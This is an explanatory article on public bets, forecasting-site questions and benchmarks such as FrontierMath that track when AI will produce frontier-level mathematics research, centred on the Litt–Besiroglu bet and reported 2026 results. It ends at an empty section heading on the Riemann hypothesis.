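# Forecasts and public bets on when AI will produce frontier-level research

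## What did Litt and Besiroglu bet on, and why did Litt concede early?

Since 2024, mathematicians, forecasters and AI researchers have bet money on when artificial intelligence will produce frontier-level research, or given dates and probabilities for it. Frontier-level research means new work as good as that of the best human specialists in a field. Besides bets, the predictions include questions on forecasting sites, sets of very hard test problems and published scenarios. One of the simplest is a bet made in March 2025 between the mathematician Daniel Litt and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu.

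An AI can assist a researcher, or it can work autonomously, without human ideas or guidance on the substance of the problem. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that in some cases programs have formulated a conjecture, proved it and verified the proof with minimal human intervention, and in others mathematicians have found new proof strategies through long chats with a language model. A forecast that "AI will do research" could mean either kind of work, so careful bettors write down resolution criteria, the conditions that decide who has won.

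The odds of a bet carry some information about what the two sides believe. Besiroglu staked $250 that AI would succeed, and Litt staked $750 that it would not. If p is the probability of success, Besiroglu's expected gain in dollars is

750p − 250(1 − p) = 1000p − 250,

which is zero when p is 0.25. Litt's expected gain is the same sum with the sign reversed. So 25% is the break-even probability, at which neither side expects to gain. A person who cares only about the money takes Litt's side at any probability below 25% and Besiroglu's at any probability above it. The odds therefore put a ceiling on Litt's probability without stating it. At 20% Litt would have expected to gain $50 and at 2% to gain $230, and the bet was worth taking either way.

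### The terms and their gaps

The bet grew out of a thread on X. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Litt, who works on number theory and algebraic geometry at the University of Toronto, started the thread on 9 March 2025 to mock what he saw as inflated predictions about AI. He thought models would do high-quality mathematical research "probably in the next couple of decades". Besiroglu thought it would happen sooner and proposed a wager. Their disagreement was about autonomy from the start. While they settled the terms, Litt added that AI would quite likely be involved in a top-level paper by 2030 but was "quite unlikely" to produce one on its own.

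Besiroglu (2025) set out the bet's conditions in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, a market on Manifold, where people trade on predictions mostly with play money. The best AI models of March 2030 must be able to generate number theory papers as good as those that the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, was publishing in 2025. The AI must work autonomously, without detailed guidance relevant to the mathematics. It may use up to $100,000 of inference compute (the computing used to run a trained model) per paper. Litt decides whether the papers are good enough. A later clarification added that the AI has to do novel research, so a text that merely passes for research would not count.

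Litt explained in the comments that the $100,000 budget was a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician produce an *Annals* paper. He and Besiroglu were really discussing whether the best models would have an absolute advantage over top mathematicians in research, and he called the bet's wording "an imperfect proxy" for that question.

Traders soon found cases where the proxy might fail. One asked whether a single paper would be enough. Litt answered that the bet was about a capability, so the AI would have to be able to do it repeatedly. He made an exception for an autonomous proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, and said traders should expect the market to resolve in Besiroglu's favour if an AI produced one. Another trader asked how to count the cost of failed attempts. If a thousand attempts cost $100,000 each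 and two of them yield an *Annals* paper, each successful run stays within its budget, but the total spending comes to $50 million per paper. Someone replied with the stricter view that the expected cost of getting a paper must be $100,000 or less, and suggested checking that Besiroglu agreed.

Litt himself raised the hardest case, in which models write excellent papers in some parts of number theory but are useless in others. He was not sure how the market should then resolve. He hoped the outcome would be clearer, but said that if it was not, he meant "to err on the side of giving the win to Tamay". Litt was both a party to the bet and its only judge, so giving doubtful cases to Besiroglu removes much of the concern about bias, although it also lowers the standard the AI has to meet.

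Traders leaned towards Besiroglu but were never sure. Besiroglu's market stood at 63% around 28 October 2025 and 56% around 17 December, and his page showed 63% again around 19 April 2026. All three prices are far above the 25% at which the two men had bet. The April price is surprisingly low, because by then Litt had said publicly that he expected to lose. One trader, writing that winter, put the chance in single digits, arguing that a model would have to sustain 25 or more pages of nonstandard argument without a mistake. Another feared that a company would announce an autonomous result after people had guided the work behind the scenes. The market also uses play money that stays locked up until 2030, so traders have little reason to correct a price quickly.

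### First Proof and the change of mind

Before 2026, Litt thought AI would probably reach the standard by 2040 but probably not by 2030. In January 2026, on the podcast of the research group Epoch AI, he still put the open problems that AI had solved at roughly the level of contest problems. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, similarly describes AI at the end of 2025 as better at mathematics than students and worse than professors. On 20 February 2026, Litt wrote on his blog, "I now expect to lose this bet."

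First Proof, an experiment by a group of research mathematicians, had taken place in between. They took ten lemmas, the smaller results proved on the way to a main theorem, from their own unpublished work. They kept their proofs of all ten encrypted while anyone could try the problems with AI. Since the answers were unpublished, a model could not have picked them up in training or found them online. This is a much better test of research ability than a contest, where the setters choose problems with neat solutions that a student can finish in a few hours.

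Litt had expected the models to solve two or three of the ten. Across all the attempts, they appeared to solve between six and eight.

There were two serious reasons to doubt the result. First, it was unclear how much human help the systems had received, which is the most important question for this bet. Second, most of the submissions were convincing nonsense, and experts began questioning some of the credible-looking ones almost as soon as the organisers released their own proofs. One team thought that six of its ten solutions were probably right, but mathematicians quickly pointed to a possible gap in at least one of those. If an expert has to pick the one good proof out of many bad ones, the expert is doing part of the research, and the AI's share is hard to measure. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, described the exercise as an experiment meant to gather feedback.

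First Proof also tested only part of what the bet required. Someone had already stated each lemma and judged it to be true and worth proving. Someone writing an *Annals* paper has to find a question worth asking, see which intermediate results would answer it, and notice when the plan is failing. Litt was right to change his forecast for this harder task, though the difference would have been a reasonable ground for leaving it alone, because he had made a specific prediction about the easier task and had been wrong by a factor of two or three, with four years still to run.

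### The concession

Litt conceded in the first days of August 2026, less than 18 months after agreeing the terms and three and a half years before the deadline. On 1 August OpenAI had announced that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had solved ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Willison (2026) reports that OpenAI described them as problems whose main result had seen no progress for at least a decade, and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each. He also points out that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without solving them. Without that number, nobody could answer the trader's earlier question about expected cost.

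Litt's concession was a forecast that AI would meet his conditions, not a claim that it had done so by August 2026. "It still has not happened," he told Be Giant, "but I expect it will happen very soon." No AI-written paper had appeared in the *Annals* either, though the bet did not require publication, only papers that Litt judged to be of that quality.

In the same interview, Litt said one of his mistakes was misjudging how fast the models would improve. In 2025 they already had superhuman knowledge, and a person who knew that much would almost certainly be doing very good mathematics. The models were not, so he inferred that they lacked other abilities, which he expected to take a long time to develop. Some of these proved much easier to acquire than he had thought, and others proved unnecessary because the models could use their superhuman strengths in place of the human skills they still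 lacked.

His other error was to imagine that a model able to produce one *Annals* paper could produce any *Annals* paper. He now called that "definitely not true", because the good work models were doing covered "a fairly small sliver" of what mathematicians do.

This second correction undermines an argument a trader made on the Manifold page. The *Annals* publishes around 40 papers a year. At $100,000 each, an AI could match that output for $4 million and produce a hundred times as much for $400 million. The trader guessed that the larger output would be worth more than a year of all human mathematics, so a win for Besiroglu would mean that runaway technological progress was already under way. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that the model can write whichever paper one wants. If it can write only a certain kind, it will run out of suitable problems or keep solving ones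 that other models have just solved.

In *The End of Mathematics*, a talk he posted on 11 August, Litt (2026) noted that three groups had produced very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were each replicating results the other had announced. He added that some of the autonomous results had a "last mile" flavour, because they finished off a problem after deep recent work by other people. A system that excels at this depends on others to do the earlier work. The terms of the bet would still have allowed such a paper. They forbid guidance, but reading the literature is not guidance, since mathematicians who publish in *Annals* also build on recent work.

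### Did later results meet the terms?

By September, Litt was making stronger claims about AI. He wrote in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt 2026) that AI systems were "autonomously resolving major open questions" and that existing systems could produce relatively high-quality results at a marginal cost of a few dollars. He still thought they were arguably worse than people at building theories, asking questions and explaining.

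On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, which are the best test of whether the AI had reached the standard. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release within days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated to cost $100 to $1,000.

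Here, unlike in August, the number of attempts is public, so one can estimate the cost of a success with failures included. About 234 of the 4,000 attempts produced full solutions, or one in 17. If failures cost about as much as successes, each full solution cost between $1,700 and $17,000, well under $100,000 even on the strict reading of the budget. The weak point of this estimate is that most of the 234 solutions are surely not good enough for the *Annals*.

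Some of them, in number theory, very probably are. In a 199-page paper, the model proved a weakened form of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis places all the important zeros of the zeta function on a single line, where the real part is 1/2. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians could exclude only a narrowing sliver. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that the result stunned leading mathematicians. The proof is also written in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check step by step, so its correctness does not depend on a human referee. However, OpenAI says that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it used far more than three hours of computing. Whether it cost less than $100,000 is unknown. A second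 candidate, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, relied on two other new results from the same release that nobody had yet confirmed.

The evidence on autonomy is good but comes mostly from OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) relays the company's statement that a single agent generated almost all of the results from a single prompt. That would easily satisfy the condition, since a prompt that states a problem is not guidance on how to solve it. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders have to rely on its statement for the rest, which is what the Manifold trader had worried about. Litt had already conceded, so he didn't need to rule on this. Given his promise to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases, the October papers would probably have been enough for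 Besiroglu to win.

The more famous result of that autumn is weaker evidence. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians used several Lean checkers to confirm the next day that every step was valid. Litt had named this theorem in his exception, but he had specified an AI that proves it autonomously. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account. Alpöge writes that he had himself and Claude combining two quite different ideas from a simplified setting, and that he "guided us to the right situation" for trying the same thing on the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he writes.

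Choosing which ideas to combine and where to apply them is the most valuable kind of mathematical guidance, so the proof does not qualify under the wording of the bet, however much of the remaining work Claude did. Litt promised to decide unclear cases in Besiroglu's favor, but this does not look like one, because Alpöge describes the guidance himself. Claude might have found the same route alone, but the proof does not show that.

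### Two other bets

Two other public bets on AI, designed differently, help show what was good about this one. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published in December 2024, Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet $20,000 against $2,000 from Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic, that AI could do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks ranged from following the plot of a film to making "Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries" with little or no human involvement, and a panel of judges would decide the result. At those odds, Brundage needed a 91% chance of winning to break even, but *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, gave him only 17% in January 2025. However, the two men warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, and both promised to donate their stakes whoever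 won, so the result decides only who picks the charities and the break-even calculation hardly applies. They also had to soften the task of translating proofs into checkable form after Litt raised concerns about it. In the other bet, Besiroglu took the sceptical side. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which he and Matthew Barnett published in April 2022, offered to bet against people who expected artificial general intelligence within a few years. It listed seven milestones, including high scores on three benchmarks, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that can do the dishes. Barnett and Besiroglu bet that no more than one would happen by 2026, at even odds, or by 2030, at three to one in their favour, and one person took each version. Whoever took the 2030 version risked $1,500 to win $500 and so needed to be more than 75% confident.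 Someone who thought short timelines 30% likely, the figure given in the post that provoked the offer, could therefore consistently decline. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, again years ahead of the deadline. Because they used numerical milestones, they didn't need a judge like Litt, but they still had to judge which tests to use, and they chose badly. When Barnett finally looked through one of the benchmarks, a collection of competition problems called MATH, he estimated that about 80% of it was simple "plug-and-chug".

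## What does FrontierMath measure, and what does a high score say about research?

Litt and Besiroglu needed a human judge because nobody has an answer key for a new theorem. A benchmark, a fixed set of test problems for comparing models, usually avoids this by using problems people have already solved. Many forecasts about AI and mathematics use FrontierMath, a benchmark that Epoch AI launched in November 2024 with problems from more than 60 mathematicians.

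Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes 300 original problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones added later as Tier 4. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant field several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI published 12 of the 350 problems and kept the rest private, because a model trained on a problem might reproduce the answer without solving it. The model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer, often a large integer or an exact formula. A program then checks whether the answer is right.

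Lucky guesses almost never work with answers like these, and grading them requires no expert. But nobody checks the argument. A model that extrapolates from an unproven pattern gets the same point as one that proves the pattern holds, even though the proof is most of the work in research.

### From 2% to 98%

At launch, the best model solved about 2% of the problems, according to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*. Epoch AI interviewed several leading mathematicians around that time. Richard Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake people at research in about ten years. Terence Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years. Both forecasts were about research rather than the benchmark, which models mastered much sooner.

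In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of FrontierMath problems. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reports that the public version of o3 scored about 10% in Epoch AI's own tests, published on 18 April 2025. Epoch AI offered three possible reasons for the gap: OpenAI may have used better supporting software, it may have given the model more computing time, and it used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290.

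By then people had another reason to distrust the 25%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it had not known. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems and had the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI was holding back. It also admits that Epoch AI had disclosed too little. A commenter on the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* called this an obvious conflict of interest. Besiroglu, answering for Epoch AI, said that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* notes that the agreement was verbal.

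The held-back solutions are a better safeguard than the promise because they allow a test. If OpenAI's models benefited from its access, they should do worse on the problems whose solutions the company lacks. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that on Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4 the pattern reversed, with the model solving 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference is statistically significant. That is mildly reassuring, but with 53 held-back solutions in the lower tiers and 20 problems in Tier 4, only a large advantage would have been detectable.

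Scores on Tier 4 rose quickly. Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, and GPT-5 Pro then set a record of 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31%, and The Decoder reports that it solved 15 problems, including four that no model had solved before. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. In September OpenAI announced a score of 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

The last step is partly due to a change in the test. On 12 June 2026 Epoch AI released a second version, after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected and seven deleted problems in Tier 4 alone, or 19 of the original 50. Correct answers were marked wrong when the answer key was wrong, so some earlier models were probably better than their scores suggested.

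The new Tier 4 is also small, with 41 private problems. Each is worth 2.4 percentage points, so Astra's score corresponds to missing one. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, found that OpenAI's launch post first gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8%, then 78% and finally 83%. Those changes amount to four problems and then two. At scores this high, the benchmark can no longer reliably rank the best models or measure further improvement.

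### One attempt or many

These scores are mostly pass@1, the share of problems a model solves when it gets one attempt at each. One can also count the problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. If a model has probability pᵢ of solving problem i on a single attempt, the share it should solve at least once in N attempts is the average over all problems of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴺ.

This can be far above pass@1 if there are many problems that the model solves only occasionally.

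Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) reports the results of running GPT-5 32 times on Tiers 1–3. GPT-5 solved an average of 29% of the problems in a single attempt (pass@1) and 46% at least once across all the runs. The first doubling of attempts added 5.4 points and the last only 1.5, so the share solved at least once seemed likely to level off below 50%. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none of them.

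The model may still be able to solve the ten problems. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time. It will succeed about once in a thousand attempts and has an 88% chance of failing 132 times in a row. Epoch AI makes the same point and would still count such a problem as within reach.

Across 127 runs by many different models, Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. It guessed that this share would not rise above 70% however many more runs were made. The June 2026 corrections weaken that estimate. Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of the problems, but it ended up correcting or deleting 43% of those in Tiers 1–3, so some of the problems that no model had solved probably contained errors.

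Which figure matters for research depends on whether anyone can tell which attempts are correct. A mathematician with 32 different answers from a model and no answer key is not much better off than with one answer. If a computer can check each attempt, as it can with a proof in Lean, one correct attempt in 32 is enough, and the other 31 only add expense.

### How the forecasts did

For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question was about the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025. The o3 announcement came partway through the survey. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that by the end of 2024, o3 had already beaten the median forecast made before the announcement. People who answered after it gave much higher numbers.

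Some forecasts were too high. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* (2024), an early median was 65.7%, with the middle half of the forecast between 52% and 78.5%. Gemini 3 Pro, one of the strongest models at the end of the year, scored 38% on Tiers 1–3 in Epoch AI's tests. The Metaculus estimate later fell to 42.4%, close to Gemini 3 Pro's score. Only 15 people made the early forecast, so it should not count for much. It was probably too high because of its starting point. Someone who expects rapid progress from 25% in December 2024 will forecast a much higher score than someone who starts from the 10% that Epoch AI measured in April.

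The forecasters did better on benchmarks as a whole. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* found that their combined 2025 forecasts were about right. In October 2025, Epoch AI projected that a model would reach 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 50%, but the projection is hard to judge because the June corrections then changed the test.

### Knowledge in place of reasoning

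A person who could answer half of these problems would almost certainly be able to do good research. The same score is much weaker evidence that a model could, because the model may have read nearly everything relevant and need only a little reasoning to connect a problem with an obscure result. Litt saw the models of 2025 this way. He asked on Epoch AI's podcast in January 2026 (*AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*) whether a tool really speeds up research if it helps people find a lemma in a paper but not have a good idea.

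Epoch AI's 2025 runs somewhat support him. ChatGPT Agent, the only system among them that could search the web, solved 14 problems that none of the others solved. Epoch AI's explanation is that some FrontierMath problems require adapting little-known results. Access to knowledge was decisive for at least those problems.

By the time he conceded the bet, Litt doubted that the distinction mattered so much, since a model's strengths can make up for missing skills. This is a good reason to judge a model by what it can produce rather than by how it reaches its answers. But FrontierMath's original problems can't test whether a model can produce new results, because someone already knows the answer to each of them.

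### Problems without known answers

Epoch AI launched a pilot of a second benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, on 27 January 2026, according to its *AI in math*. The benchmark consists of unsolved problems whose solutions a program can check. One was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square table of 1s and −1s with 668 rows and columns, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians had failed to find one for decades, but a computer can check a proposed table almost instantly by comparing its rows.

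Epoch AI calls such a checking program a verifier. It acknowledges in *About FrontierMath* that verifiers limit what the benchmark can cover. They suit problems that ask for a particular object or algorithm, and AI may turn out to be especially good at those. A verifier can also confirm that an object has the right properties, but not that no such object exists. Epoch AI therefore estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems have no solution a model could submit.

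An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Dan Romik and Litt, reviewed the problems. They come in four grades of significance. A "Moderately Interesting" problem is at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on it. A strong researcher would be happy to produce a "Solid Result" as typical work. A "Major Advance" would interest people across a broad area such as number theory, and a "Breakthrough" would interest most mathematicians and be a candidate for the best result of the year.

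The first solution came in March 2026, when AI settled the Brian–Larson conjecture, a problem about hypergraphs (networks in which one link can join more than two points). In July Epoch AI removed the problem after deciding that it did not reach even the lowest grade. Epoch AI had graded cautiously to avoid downgrading problems after they were solved. It may have corrected an honest mistake, but a problem also tends to look easier once someone has solved it. A forecaster who had counted the March result as a milestone would have had to drop it four months later.

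Two solutions in August raised the question of whether humans or AI deserved the credit. Epoch AI provisionally marked the Hadamard problem as solved by AI after an Anthropic researcher credited three people and Claude. It marked another problem, about polynomials whose symmetries form a group called M23, as solved by humans. AI had also contributed to that one, and one of the solution's authors said nobody could draw a sharp line between the human and the AI reasoning. Under the rule at the time, AI got the credit only if the core ideas were unambiguously its own.

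On 16 September Epoch AI introduced a third label, "human + AI", for problems that people probably could not have solved without AI but that AI did not solve autonomously. Epoch suggests counting these as AI solutions in analyses with only two categories. That reverses the old default, so a forecast of how many problems "AI" will solve can come true because of the relabelling alone. The bet between Litt and Besiroglu would have excluded most "human + AI" work.

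### The Erdős problems

Most open problems require a proof of a general statement, which a verifier cannot check. FrontierMath Erdős, released on 1 September 2026, uses Lean instead. A model receives a conjecture written in Lean and has to prove or disprove it. Bloom, who runs a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) included a problem only if a human solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and no human help. The bet had allowed more than 300 times that amount for a paper.

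*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and four other models solved none. The full Astra run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. Yet within weeks OpenAI was publishing hundreds of solutions to open problems, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

The small budget explains some of this contrast. Astra also disproved Erdős's 1931 conjecture about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. This was probably the oldest of his problems still open, but the solution did not count because it cost $405. Spending more did not help much beyond that. Astra's failed attempts had actually used between $545 and $572 each because of a pricing mix-up. Adamczewski and Bloom also describe later attempts, many with larger budgets, that brought the total cost to over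 $220,000 and the number of solved problems to five. Astra solved two of the five every time it tried. It failed in all 172 of its attempts on 56 of the other problems.

Lean is a further obstacle, because a model may find a proof but be unable to write it in a form that the computer accepts. An OpenAI model's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026 took 18 pages, and the Lean version later ran to 1.2 million lines. Only 42% of the results that OpenAI released in October came with a complete Lean proof, according to Leech and colleagues, so a benchmark that requires one would have missed the other 58%.

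Selection matters more for the headlines. OpenAI's October results covered only 9% of the problems it had tried, even counting partial solutions, and the public heard most about the best of them. Bloom, by contrast, chose difficult problems and fixed his list in advance. The Riemann proof also had human guidance, which Epoch AI's rules exclude.

But budget and selection cannot be the whole explanation, because people and AI systems soon solved some of the same 68 problems. They had solved 17 by 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. The average result in that release probably cost close to Epoch AI's limit, so the most likely reason for the difference is that OpenAI's unreleased model was much better than the Astra model Epoch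 AI had tested. The 17 solutions are not a benchmark score, because they could come from anyone, after any number of attempts, but they show how quickly a correct measurement of one model can become a poor guide to what AI can do.

A model could score much higher on the Erdős problems and still be unable to do a large part of research. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the right lemma is often much harder than proving it. In all the FrontierMath benchmarks, a mathematician has already found the problem before the model starts.

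## What did forecasters expect of AI-made discoveries, and what happened?

A forecaster can ask when AI will solve a famous open problem instead of using a benchmark. Forecasting sites have mostly picked the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Six were still open when people made the forecasts discussed here.

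### Reading a date forecast

Metaculus forecasters answer a "when" question by spreading their probability over a range of dates. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site combines their answers into a community prediction, the median of all forecasts with recent ones counting for more. It shows the median date of this prediction, with half the probability on each side, and two quartiles, with a quarter of the probability before the lower one and a quarter after the upper one. Some probability may also lie beyond the ends of the scale.

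Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asked forecasters when an AI would settle a Millennium Prize problem. To count, the AI must be "operating independently", and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must publish the proof. In January 2025, the median prediction from 14 forecasters was December 2033, with quartiles of January 2030 and June 2046.

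The forecasters thought AI would probably find a solution either within five years or much later. They put 39.3% of their probability before January 2030, where the scale starts, so the true lower quartile was earlier than the January 2030 date shown. They put only 10.7% on the almost four years between then and their median date, in about 2033. Another 25% fell between the median and June 2046, 17.6% between then and 2070, and 7.4% later still.

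By August 2025, the Metaculus question had 18 forecasters and a median of August 2035. Probability had shifted from both ends of the range towards the middle. The chance of a date before 2030 had fallen to 26.8%, and the upper quartile had moved earlier, to October 2044. With so few forecasters, four newcomers could cause much of this shift without anyone changing their mind.

Small differences between readings are even less informative, because an archived page can show a forecast from before the date it was archived. Copies from 22 January and 23 February 2025 show identical figures for this question. For another Metaculus question, *When will a computer program be listed as an author*, a January copy shows a median of March 2034 instead of December 2033.

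### Solving a problem and publishing a paper

More people answered a simpler question that isinlor (2020), in *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, had put to Metaculus. In December 2024 Metaculus gave a 40% chance, with a range of 20% to 65%, so the forecasters disagreed widely. Three other questions were about publication. One was when the *Annals of Mathematics* would list a program as an author. Metaculus' *When will an AI-written paper first get published* concerned the top 50 scientific journals, and Metaculus' *Will a paper with an AI as an author be published* the three main machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. On Manifold, traders priced Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*

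The table gives their forecasts, with the number of forecasters in brackets where the site showed it clearly. All but the last row are from Metaculus.

| Question | Winter 2024–25 | July–November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves the next Millennium problem | 40% in December (223) | 38% in November (230) | – |
| Program is an author in the *Annals* | May 2030 (29) | November 2029, in August | December 2028 (32) |
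| AI-written paper in a top-50 journal | June 2029 (22) | September 2028, in August (23) | November 2027 (23) |
| AI is an author at a major machine-learning conference before 2028 | – | 80% in September | 63% (118) |
| Someone proves the Riemann hypothesis | – | December 2059, in November (21) | – |
| AI solves a Millennium problem before 2030 | – | 31% in July | – |

Between January and August 2025, Metaculus forecasts for the two publication dates moved six and nine months earlier, while the forecast for an independent Millennium solution moved 20 months later. By June 2026, the forecast publication dates had moved another ten months or so earlier. Forecasters can consistently expect AI papers sooner and great theorems later, since most published papers don't solve famous problems. But these samples are small too. Another June reading, with 24 forecasters instead of 23, put the top-50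 paper in February 2028, almost three months later than the other reading.

The authorship questions also depend on rules that have little to do with AI's ability. A question about listed authors does not count a paper written entirely by AI but signed by a person. Kalshi's *Will a paper with AI as an author be published in 2025?* (2025), a real-money market on the same three conferences, resolved "no". On Metaculus, the forecast chance of such a paper before 2028 fell from 80% in September 2025 to 63% the following June, although models improved a great deal in between. NeurIPS ran a detector on the 969 submissions to its 2026 position paper track, which required papers to be substantially human-written. The detector found AI-generated text throughout 273 of them, or 28%. People who submit AI text against the rules have good reason not to name the AI as an author.

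Manifold's prices need as much caution as Metaculus's medians. In July 2025, traders in Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* also put 31% on the years 2025 to 2029, while traders in a Manifold market with almost the same title put 55% on the same years that day. Both markets had so few traders that neither price meant much.

### How bold were the forecasts?

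Although some of these forecasts now look timid, they were bold by historical standards. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* examined conjectures listed on Wikipedia and found that they had a half-life of about 100 years. If that rate holds, the probability that someone settles a given conjecture within t years is

1 − 2^(−t/100),

however long it has already been open. The median date for the Riemann hypothesis would then always be a century away. With six such problems and independent chances, the median wait for the first solution is a sixth as long, or about 17 years.

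In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected the Riemann hypothesis to take another 34 years to resolve. Their median date for the next solution to any Millennium problem was September 2031, just under six years away. Both forecasts imply progress about three times as fast as the historical rate. AI Impacts warns that its data are probably biased, and the Millennium problems are harder than most conjectures on Wikipedia, so the forecasters may have assumed a larger acceleration than this. They expected mathematics to speed up, but by far less than it did.

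### Navier–Stokes

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the standard equations for fluid flow. Mathematicians had wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can develop a singularity, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives a proof that this can happen to a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. About 10,000 agents (copies of the model that work on their own and exchange messages) found the proof in 88 hours. Another model took 17 more hours to write it in Lean and check it. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* cites an OpenAI researcher's estimate that the computing cost several million dollars, which would have been far over Litt and Besiroglu's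 budget.

I would count the AI as "operating independently", and the Navier–Stokes proof as autonomous in the sense of the Litt–Besiroglu bet, because the role of OpenAI's staff was closer to managing a research group than to doing its mathematics. The staff first set groups of agents to work on all the open Millennium problems. When about 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used an AI tool to collect and share the groups' best insights. Telling agents to build on a particular result is a mathematical hint, but the agents had produced that result themselves.

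The agents depended on earlier human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had found a way to combine infinitely many smooth flows into one with a singularity, but the force it required was not smooth. The AI's main contribution was to make that force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The AI's work looks like another of the "last mile" results Litt had described a month earlier.

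The dispute over unpublished work is harder to settle. OpenAI started the project after hearing a rumour about Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. The two had been using several companies' models, including OpenAI's, on related problems. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had benefited from this work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work before its release, and points out that the proofs differ significantly. It cannot rule out that de-identified data from the two men's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this is unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the issue as whether researchers can safely use the companies' tools for unpublished discoveries. The dispute is also a problem for forecasting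 questions, because outsiders cannot check what influenced a private model.

### The Riemann hypothesis

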